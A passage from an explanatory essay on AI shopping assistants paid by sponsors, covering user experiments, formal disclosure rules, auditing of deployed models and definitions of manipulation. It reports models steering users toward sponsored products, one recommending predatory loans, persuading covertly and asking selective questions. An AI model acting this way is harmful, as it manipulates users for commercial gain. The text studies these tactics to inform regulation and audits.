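Customers who do suspect a bias have an easy defense, at least against this kind of steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the sponsored product would harm the user. In Wu and colleagues' version of the harmful-product test, which involved predatory loans, GPT-5.1 recommended the harmful service 71 percent of the time.

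### How people respond to a biased adviser

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) put people in the role of receiver in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In their study, 2,012 regular e-book readers used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers picked one book in five at random as "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

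The last column shows how well participants identified the promoted books. It gives the average share of each participant's guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists them first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral language | 27% | 4% |
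| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides it | 41% | 10% |

The conversation itself made little difference. The large effect appeared only when the instructions told the model to persuade, and it was similar for all five models. Outright fabrication was rare. The models mostly praised the sponsored books, tailored the praise to the reader and described the alternatives briefly or with reservations. Among the tactics that made the alternatives less appealing, brief descriptions and reservations were most strongly associated with success. Personalization was the only form of praise clearly associated with success.

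The difference between 61 and 56 percent was too small to rule out chance, even though the labels should have helped a rational receiver a great deal. She could have used them to see which products the adviser had an interest in, and discounted what it wrote about them. Knowing that an adviser is biased is evidently not enough for most people to correct for the bias. They would also have to work out how a neutral adviser would have described all the books, including the ones this adviser hardly mentioned.

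By Sobel's definitions, the experiment gives strong evidence of influence but only weak evidence of damage. When participants could trade their book for $1, those whom the chatbot had steered kept it about as often as the others did. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. Damage would be easier to see if the sponsored product were, for example, a flight at twice the price.

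The study is limited evidence about advisers in real use. It covered one shopping session and one cheap product, and people may be more careful with a loan or a medical decision. But a real sponsor would choose whom to target, which could make persuasion more effective than it was in the study, where the books were picked at random.

Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI has begun to include advertisements in ChatGPT. How Salvi and colleagues' results apply to such a service depends on what advertisers can influence. If they influence only which products the user sees first, the closest comparison is the neutral chatbot, where 27 percent chose a sponsored book. If they influence the instructions behind the answer, the closest comparison is the persuasive chatbot, where 61 percent did. If the company also trains the model on sales, the closest comparison is the Old Bailey prosecutor, though none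 of these studies has tested such a model on human customers.

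## What should an AI adviser be required to do?

Suppose a shopping assistant earns a commission whenever a user buys a certain product. The product suits 30 percent of the users who ask about it, and the assistant can tell from what a user says whether it suits her. A user gets a payoff of 1 if she buys a product that suits her or turns down one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The prior and payoffs are the same as the judge's, so users who get no advice don't buy, and 70 in 100 of them choose correctly.

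A regulator or the company itself could hold this assistant to any of several rules. To compare them, we first assume that users know how the assistant works and reason correctly.

### Four rules for one product

The first rule bans false statements and requires the company to publish the assistant's disclosure rule. The assistant can comply by recommending the product to every user it suits and to three in seven of the others. "I recommend this product" is then a true statement about the published rule's output. The product suits only half of the users who get a recommendation, so the results match the prosecutor's, with 60 sales and 70 correct choices per 100 users.

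The duty to publish helps the assistant here, even though it sounds like a protection for users. With a binding public rule, the assistant sells to 60 users, twice as many as it would if it couldn't bind itself to a rule and could only prove that the product suits a user or stay silent.

A second rule lets the assistant recommend only what the user would accept given the message. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) builds this condition into a model of a misaligned AI adviser. With one product, the result is the same as before, because a user at even odds is willing to buy. The rule screens out advice that an informed user would reject, but the remaining advice may not benefit her.

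Yachbes and Tardos also provide a simple way to count what is lost under each rule. When the product suits a user and she buys it, she adds one sale and one correct choice. When it doesn't suit her, she adds a sale if she buys it or a correct choice if she doesn't. So if the product suits 30 of 100 users, they can produce at most 2 × 30 + 70 = 130 sales and correct choices combined. Once the assistant recommends the product to everyone it suits, every further sale means one fewer correct choice.

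A third rule bans deception in Sobel's sense. Recommending the product to a user it doesn't suit is deceptive, like a "guilty" report on an innocent defendant. The assistant can avoid deception only by revealing whether the product suits each user or by telling everyone the same thing. Telling everyone the same thing sells nothing, so the assistant reveals who the product suits. It makes 30 sales, and all 100 users choose correctly.

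A middle rule could require, for example, that users get at least half the value of full information. Full information is worth 30 extra correct choices per 100 users, so the assistant must provide 15 of them. It can then recommend the product to 15 of the 70 users it doesn't suit, which gives 45 sales and 85 correct choices. In general, if the required share is *k*, sales are 60 − 30*k* and correct choices are 70 + 30*k*. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) develops general methods for finding a sender's best disclosure rule when the law sets a minimum level of disclosure.

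| Rule | Sales per 100 users | Correct choices per 100 | Chance that a recommended product suits the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 70 | |
| No false statements, plus a published rule | 60 | 70 | 50% |
| Recommend only what the user would accept | 60 | 70 | 50% |
| Users keep half the value of full information | 45 | 85 | 67% |
| No deception (Sobel) | 30 | 100 | 100% |

Adding products doesn't necessarily help users. If each product's suitability is independent of the others, Yachbes and Tardos prove that the assistant's best rule still leaves users with no gain. If the products are related, a message about one can reveal something about another, and users may benefit. In an example with six products, users make 3.1 correct choices on their own, 3.9 with the assistant and 6 with full information, so the assistant gives them about 28 percent of the available gain. The proof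 also shows that users can never get more than half of that gain. In this model, the middle rule therefore requires at least as much as users could ever get from a self-interested adviser who is free to choose the disclosure rule.

### What a checker would have to know

Some of these rules are harder to enforce than others. The simplest way to check compliance is to invent test users, decide in advance whether the product suits each one, and see what the assistant tells them.

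| Rule | What a checker must know | What test users can supply |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements | The state | The state |
| The published rule is accurate | The state and the disclosure rule | Both |
| Recommend only what the user would accept | The disclosure rule, and users' beliefs and goals | The disclosure rule |
| Users keep half the value of full information | The state, the disclosure rule, and users' beliefs and goals | The state and the disclosure rule |
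| No deception (Sobel) | The state, and users' beliefs after every message the assistant could have sent | The state |

Estimating the disclosure rule takes fairly little work. The checker can question an assistant 200 times under identical conditions, which nobody could do with a human salesman. With 200 test users whom the product doesn't suit, the checker can estimate the share who get a recommendation to within about 7 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish an assistant that recommends the product to 43 percent of such users, as in the first rule, from one that recommends it to 21 percent, as in the middle rule.

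But the checker also needs to know how many real users the product suits. If the true share were 20 percent, a recommendation under the first rule would mean only a 37 percent chance of a good match, and an informed user would refuse it. Users' goals are even harder to know, because the checker decides what a test user wants and may leave out things that real users care about.

If users reason correctly, the checker can calculate their beliefs from the prior and the disclosure rule. Otherwise, someone has to measure them. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) audits travel assistants by having a simulated traveler consider the same trip twice, once after a message from an assistant with information about the commission and once after a plain factual description. With one language model playing the traveler, the assistant's message produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 pairs than the factual description.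 With another, it produced 3.5 more. Liu used trips that the traveler was close to accepting or refusing anyway, so these aren't rates for ordinary customers. The difference between the two simulated travelers shows why a checker can't judge steering from the assistant's text alone. Liu points out that laws such as Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act prohibit manipulative interfaces without specifying a test for them.

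Calibration looks like an easier standard, but it doesn't rule out the shopping assistant's strategy. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. The assistant can tell 60 users that the product has a 50 percent chance of suiting them, tell the other 40 that it won't, and be perfectly calibrated. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* that every disclosure rule corresponds to a perfectly calibrated predictor.

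Tang and colleagues work with a weaker condition, *decision calibration*, which requires predictions to be right on average among the users they lead to each action. The number of samples needed to learn such a predictor doesn't grow with the number of kinds of user. The condition guarantees that users couldn't do better by consistently replacing one action with another. This holds for the assistant's 60 buyers, since they would be right just as often if they all refused. The condition protects users from harm but doesn't ensure that they gain anything.

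Even a small tolerance for error can remove that protection. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a self-interested predictor with a fixed allowance for miscalibration and users who take its predictions at face value. If the shopping assistant's stated probabilities may be wrong by 5 percentage points on average, it can tell 70 users that the product has a 50 percent chance of suiting them, although it suits only 43 percent of them. Sales rise to 70 and correct choices fall to 60, so users do worse than with no assistant. Each point of tolerance adds two sales and reduces the number of correct choices by two.

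Test users also have to use the same version of the assistant as the public. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI shopping advice relied on queries written by the researchers and on companies' APIs. An app may add standing instructions, including any about sponsors, that the API lacks.

### Is a deployed model committed to a disclosure rule?

The first rule in the table assumes that the assistant can commit itself, and researchers disagree about whether language models can. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats the release of a model as a commitment, because training is expensive, the model's parameters stay the same after release, and the model retains little from one conversation to the next. In effect, the company has chosen in advance how the model will respond to anything a user might say.

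Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their experiments because a model speaks after it sees the facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified. The first reason is weak. The prosecutor's laboratory also examines the evidence before it reports, but it is committed because somebody fixed the procedure beforehand. The second is much stronger, because commitment requires that the receiver know the rule and that the sender be unable to change it.

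Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine companies disclose about their models. All nine label their models with dates or version numbers, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering users is the one described in the company's safety documents. Outsiders also can't see a model's standing instructions, so a company could use them to favor a sponsor without changing the model.

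A fixed version number doesn't solve the problem, because a company can still change the software or the instructions around the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with modified instructions. It adds that outsiders rarely monitor these services because most methods for detecting changes are so expensive. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing a model from drift in a model that keeps its name, and notes that most existing tests look for replacement.

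*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a cheaper test that uses only the text of the answers to detect whether a company has secretly sent some requests to a different model. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it raised a false alarm no more than 7 percent of the time on honest services. But it is designed to ignore ordinary differences in configuration, including default standing instructions, so it could catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model and still miss one that tells the same model to favor a sponsor.

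A deployed model therefore has a fairly stable disclosure rule between updates, but its users don't know the rule and the company can change it. This commitment is weaker than the prosecutor's, though it may be enough for a seller. The calculation for partial credibility in the courtroom applies here too. The shopping assistant can still sell to 60 users if its published rule governs only four in seven of its answers, as long as users know this and the company makes the published rule more accurate to compensate.

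Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a company to disclose a change to its model, or re-evaluate the model, if the change affects its capabilities, shifts its behavior or alters certain components. They also want legal protection for testing in the public interest, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that may discourage it. These duties would make sampling more reliable, but they would also strengthen the commitment that lets the assistant sell to 60 users instead of 30. Users would therefore benefit most if the law also set a minimum value for the advice.

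Collina and colleagues expect the argument for commitment to weaken as AI agents remember more and adapt over time, and suggest that cheap-talk models may then describe these agents better.

### True evidence that leads to a worse choice

Instead of the disclosure rule, a regulator might require that the assistant's advice make users' beliefs more accurate, but this can fail even when every statement is true.

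Suppose a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones that have the same price. She thinks the first pair is worth $100 to her and the second $200, so she plans to take the second. In fact they are worth $50 and $67. The assistant shows her a large number of genuine reviews of the second pair. She correctly lowers her estimate of it to $67, still believes that the first is worth $100, and takes the first. Her beliefs are much more accurate than before, but she has lost $17 by switching.

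The assistant has followed both a ban on false statements and a rule that beliefs must improve. Its message is still damaging by Sobel's definition, because the user would have made a better choice if it had said nothing. A user who knew that the assistant earned more on the first pair would ask why it showed her reviews of only the second, but when users don't ask, the harm becomes systematic.

An assistant can produce the same effect with its questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests a simulated shopping assistant that tends to ask about features on which the sponsored product does well. The user may answer truthfully, and the part of the system that makes the final recommendation may follow her answers faithfully and have no information about who the sponsor is. The system can still recommend an inferior product because the assistant never asked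 about the feature she cares about most. The test is synthetic and doesn't measure harm to actual shoppers, but it shows that checking the final recommendation against the user's answers isn't enough.

A rule about the value of advice would cover both cases, because it depends on the choice the user makes. The drawback is that the checker has to know what she wants, including wants she never mentioned.

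### Who chooses what to leave out?

Users can't read everything, so requiring an AI adviser to disclose all the evidence would not be enough to prevent one-sided advice. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, notes that limited attention makes selection a normal part of communication, as when an employer accepts no more than three letters of recommendation. If an assistant buried a product's one serious fault among 200 accurate details, hardly any users would learn of the fault, even though the assistant had disclosed it.

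A fairer standard compares the assistant's selection with the best selection of the same length. If the three most useful facts would let only 90 users in 100 choose correctly, the best advice adds 20 correct choices, and a rule that protects half of that value should require 10. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an algorithm can show a person only some features of a case. It treats the choice of features as a disclosure rule and allows for naive users, who matter here because they may not ask why the algorithm left out the other features.

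Finding the best selection of facts can be very hard because each fact can change the significance of the others. A laptop's low weight counts in its favor until the shopper learns that the maker saved weight by using a smaller battery. Wojtowicz considers a sender who has a list of facts and wants to know whether some subset would raise the receiver's belief in a claim above a given level. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

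The proof converts the exact cover problem, which is known to be hard, into a persuasion problem. Solving exact cover means choosing sets from an overlapping collection so that each element appears in exactly one chosen set. Wojtowicz turns each set into a fact, so that a selection of facts makes the claim certain only if the corresponding sets form an exact cover. A quick general method for persuasion would therefore also solve exact cover quickly.

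Wojtowicz uses this result to explain why law and advertising have needed so much skilled labor, and why people accept others' arguments even when all the facts are public. A user can easily follow an assistant's case for a product, but finding the best case against it may take far more work. AI that makes arguments easier to find could therefore help persuaders more than the people they persuade, unless users have similar help.

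The result also makes Sobel's standard harder to enforce. A checker who wants to show that a selection of facts was deceptive has to find another selection that would have given the truth a higher probability, which is the same kind of search. But NP-completeness describes only the hardest cases. When each fact is a separate measurement of the same quantity, the seller can pick the highest ones, and a checker who has the full list will spot this immediately.

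### What would users think if they knew more?

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people do. People tolerate mild deception from one another partly because they understand human motives and have roughly equal abilities. An AI system could personalize such deception for millions of people, and might become skilled enough to do serious damage without saying anything false.

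Under Tarsney's standard, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and had enough time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to move her choice away from the one she would endorse under those conditions. Neither definition depends on what the system intends. By these definitions, the headphone reviews are manipulative but not deceptive about the second pair's value, because they improve the shopper's estimate of it but worsen her choice.

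For the original shopping assistant, the test requires full disclosure if it applies to each user separately, but permits 60 sales if it applies to the recommendation in general. When the product doesn't suit a user, the recommendation moves her belief and her choice away from what she would endorse if she knew everything. But the assistant sends the same recommendation to 60 users, and it leads 30 of them to choose better and 30 to choose worse, so it has no overall tendency to improve or worsen their choices.

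The standard depends on what users would endorse, not on what a regulator thinks is good for them. This makes it laborious to apply, because an evaluator would have to compare people's beliefs before the advice, after it, and after careful study of the subject. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model and concludes that nobody could do it for every customized version.

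Tarsney therefore proposes "defensive systems", AI programs that would add context to other systems' output and flag models that often mislead. To support them, companies would have to reveal which model produced a text, what instructions it received and what it wrote before anyone edited it. For the shopping assistant, disclosing the instructions matters most, because it would show whether the company had told the model to favor a sponsor. Disclosure alone may not change much, since warnings and labels had little clear effect on what e-book buyers chose. A defensive system could also describe the alternatives that the assistant neglected, which a label can't do.

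*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a related interface that points out manipulative tactics in a model's answers. It defines manipulation mainly as exploiting weaknesses in people's judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. An assistant that openly followed its published rule would probably not count as manipulative under either definition, because it pressures nobody and hides nothing, even though its users gain nothing. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, warns that the chosen definition determines what designers look for. A company that thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will disclose its sponsors but may do nothing more.

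### Could rival advisers protect users?

If regulators can't make one assistant serve its users, competition between several might. Collina and colleagues show that users can do almost as well with a group of biased advisers as with one perfectly aligned adviser, as long as the biases cancel out. More exactly, some weighted combination of the advisers' payoffs must match the user's payoff, apart from a constant, to within an error ε:

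|*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

In one example, a doctor consults several AI systems that all favor good treatment for the patient, but each also favors the drugs of the company behind it. A prescription that benefits one company works against the others, so averaging across the systems cancels these preferences and leaves the patient's interest.

In equilibrium, the user's expected payoff is then at most 2ε below what an aligned adviser would give her. If it were lower, any of the advisers could raise it by switching to the disclosure rule that an aligned adviser would use. The advisers' weighted average payoff closely follows hers, so it would rise too, and at least one of them would gain by switching, which can't happen in equilibrium. If ε were 0.075 in a version of the shopping example with several suitable advisers, at least 85 users in 100 would choose correctly, the same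 number as under the middle rule.

The basic result also assumes that an aligned adviser could tell the user which action is best. Collina and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary if the user first evaluates all the advisers and then uses only the best one.

In this theory, each adviser may be badly biased, but together they must put some weight on the user's interests. The original shopping assistant wouldn't fit, because its payoff depends only on its commission. Combining several such assistants wouldn't help, since no weighting of their payoffs would depend on whether the product suits the user. Shared biases are also a problem, because if every assistant earns more when users buy something instead of nothing, averaging won't remove the pressure to buy.

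To test whether biases cancel, Collina and colleagues prompted a model in 100 different ways to rate films as an average viewer would. Measured against real viewers' ratings, the best weighted average of these versions had about 71 percent less error than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than that single version. The versions differed only in the wording of their instructions, so the test is better evidence about accidental errors than about commercial bias.

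The theory also requires advisers to reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute, and users to know each adviser's disclosure rule and respond to it well. Collina and colleagues relax the demands on users in one version but acknowledge that the model is highly stylized.

Getting a second opinion is a weaker protection. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies an adviser whose client may also consult her own AI. If the adviser knows that she always does, he can predict what it will tell her and adjust his recommendation to cancel its effect. He can't do this when he is unsure whether she will consult it, because no single recommendation suits both cases. In this model the client's AI doesn't respond to the adviser, whereas the rivals in Collina and colleagues' model compete to influence her.

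### Different rules for advisers and sellers

One proposal is to give buyers and sellers separate assistants. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should stay on the buyer's side, even when that means showing her competing brands or telling her that nothing meets her needs. It proposes that merchants sell through a separate agent that openly represents them and has access to verified facts about the products.

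This division makes it easier to choose among the rules. Someone who consults a general assistant expects help with her own decision, so the assistant should tell her what it knows that would change her choice, as far as her attention allows. In the shopping example, this means 30 sales and 100 correct choices. A sales agent could have more freedom, but a published rule isn't enough, because it allows 60 sales that leave users no better off. The agent should also have to give users a minimum value, which a regulator can check with test users if their goals are simple, as they are for a flight or a phone contract.

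The minimum should rise with the harm a bad purchase can do. If a wrong purchase does nine times as much harm as a missed opportunity, informed users will buy only when they are at least 90 percent sure the purchase is right for them, the same probability the judge required for guilt. An honest seller can then persuade at most 33 in 100 of them to buy. Uninformed users don't have this protection. *Just Ask for a Table* identifies harmful sponsored products as the case that matters for policy.

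The separation would also need checking, because a company that owned both agents could have the general assistant send users to the sales agent too readily. Those referrals would themselves be recommendations that could earn the company money.
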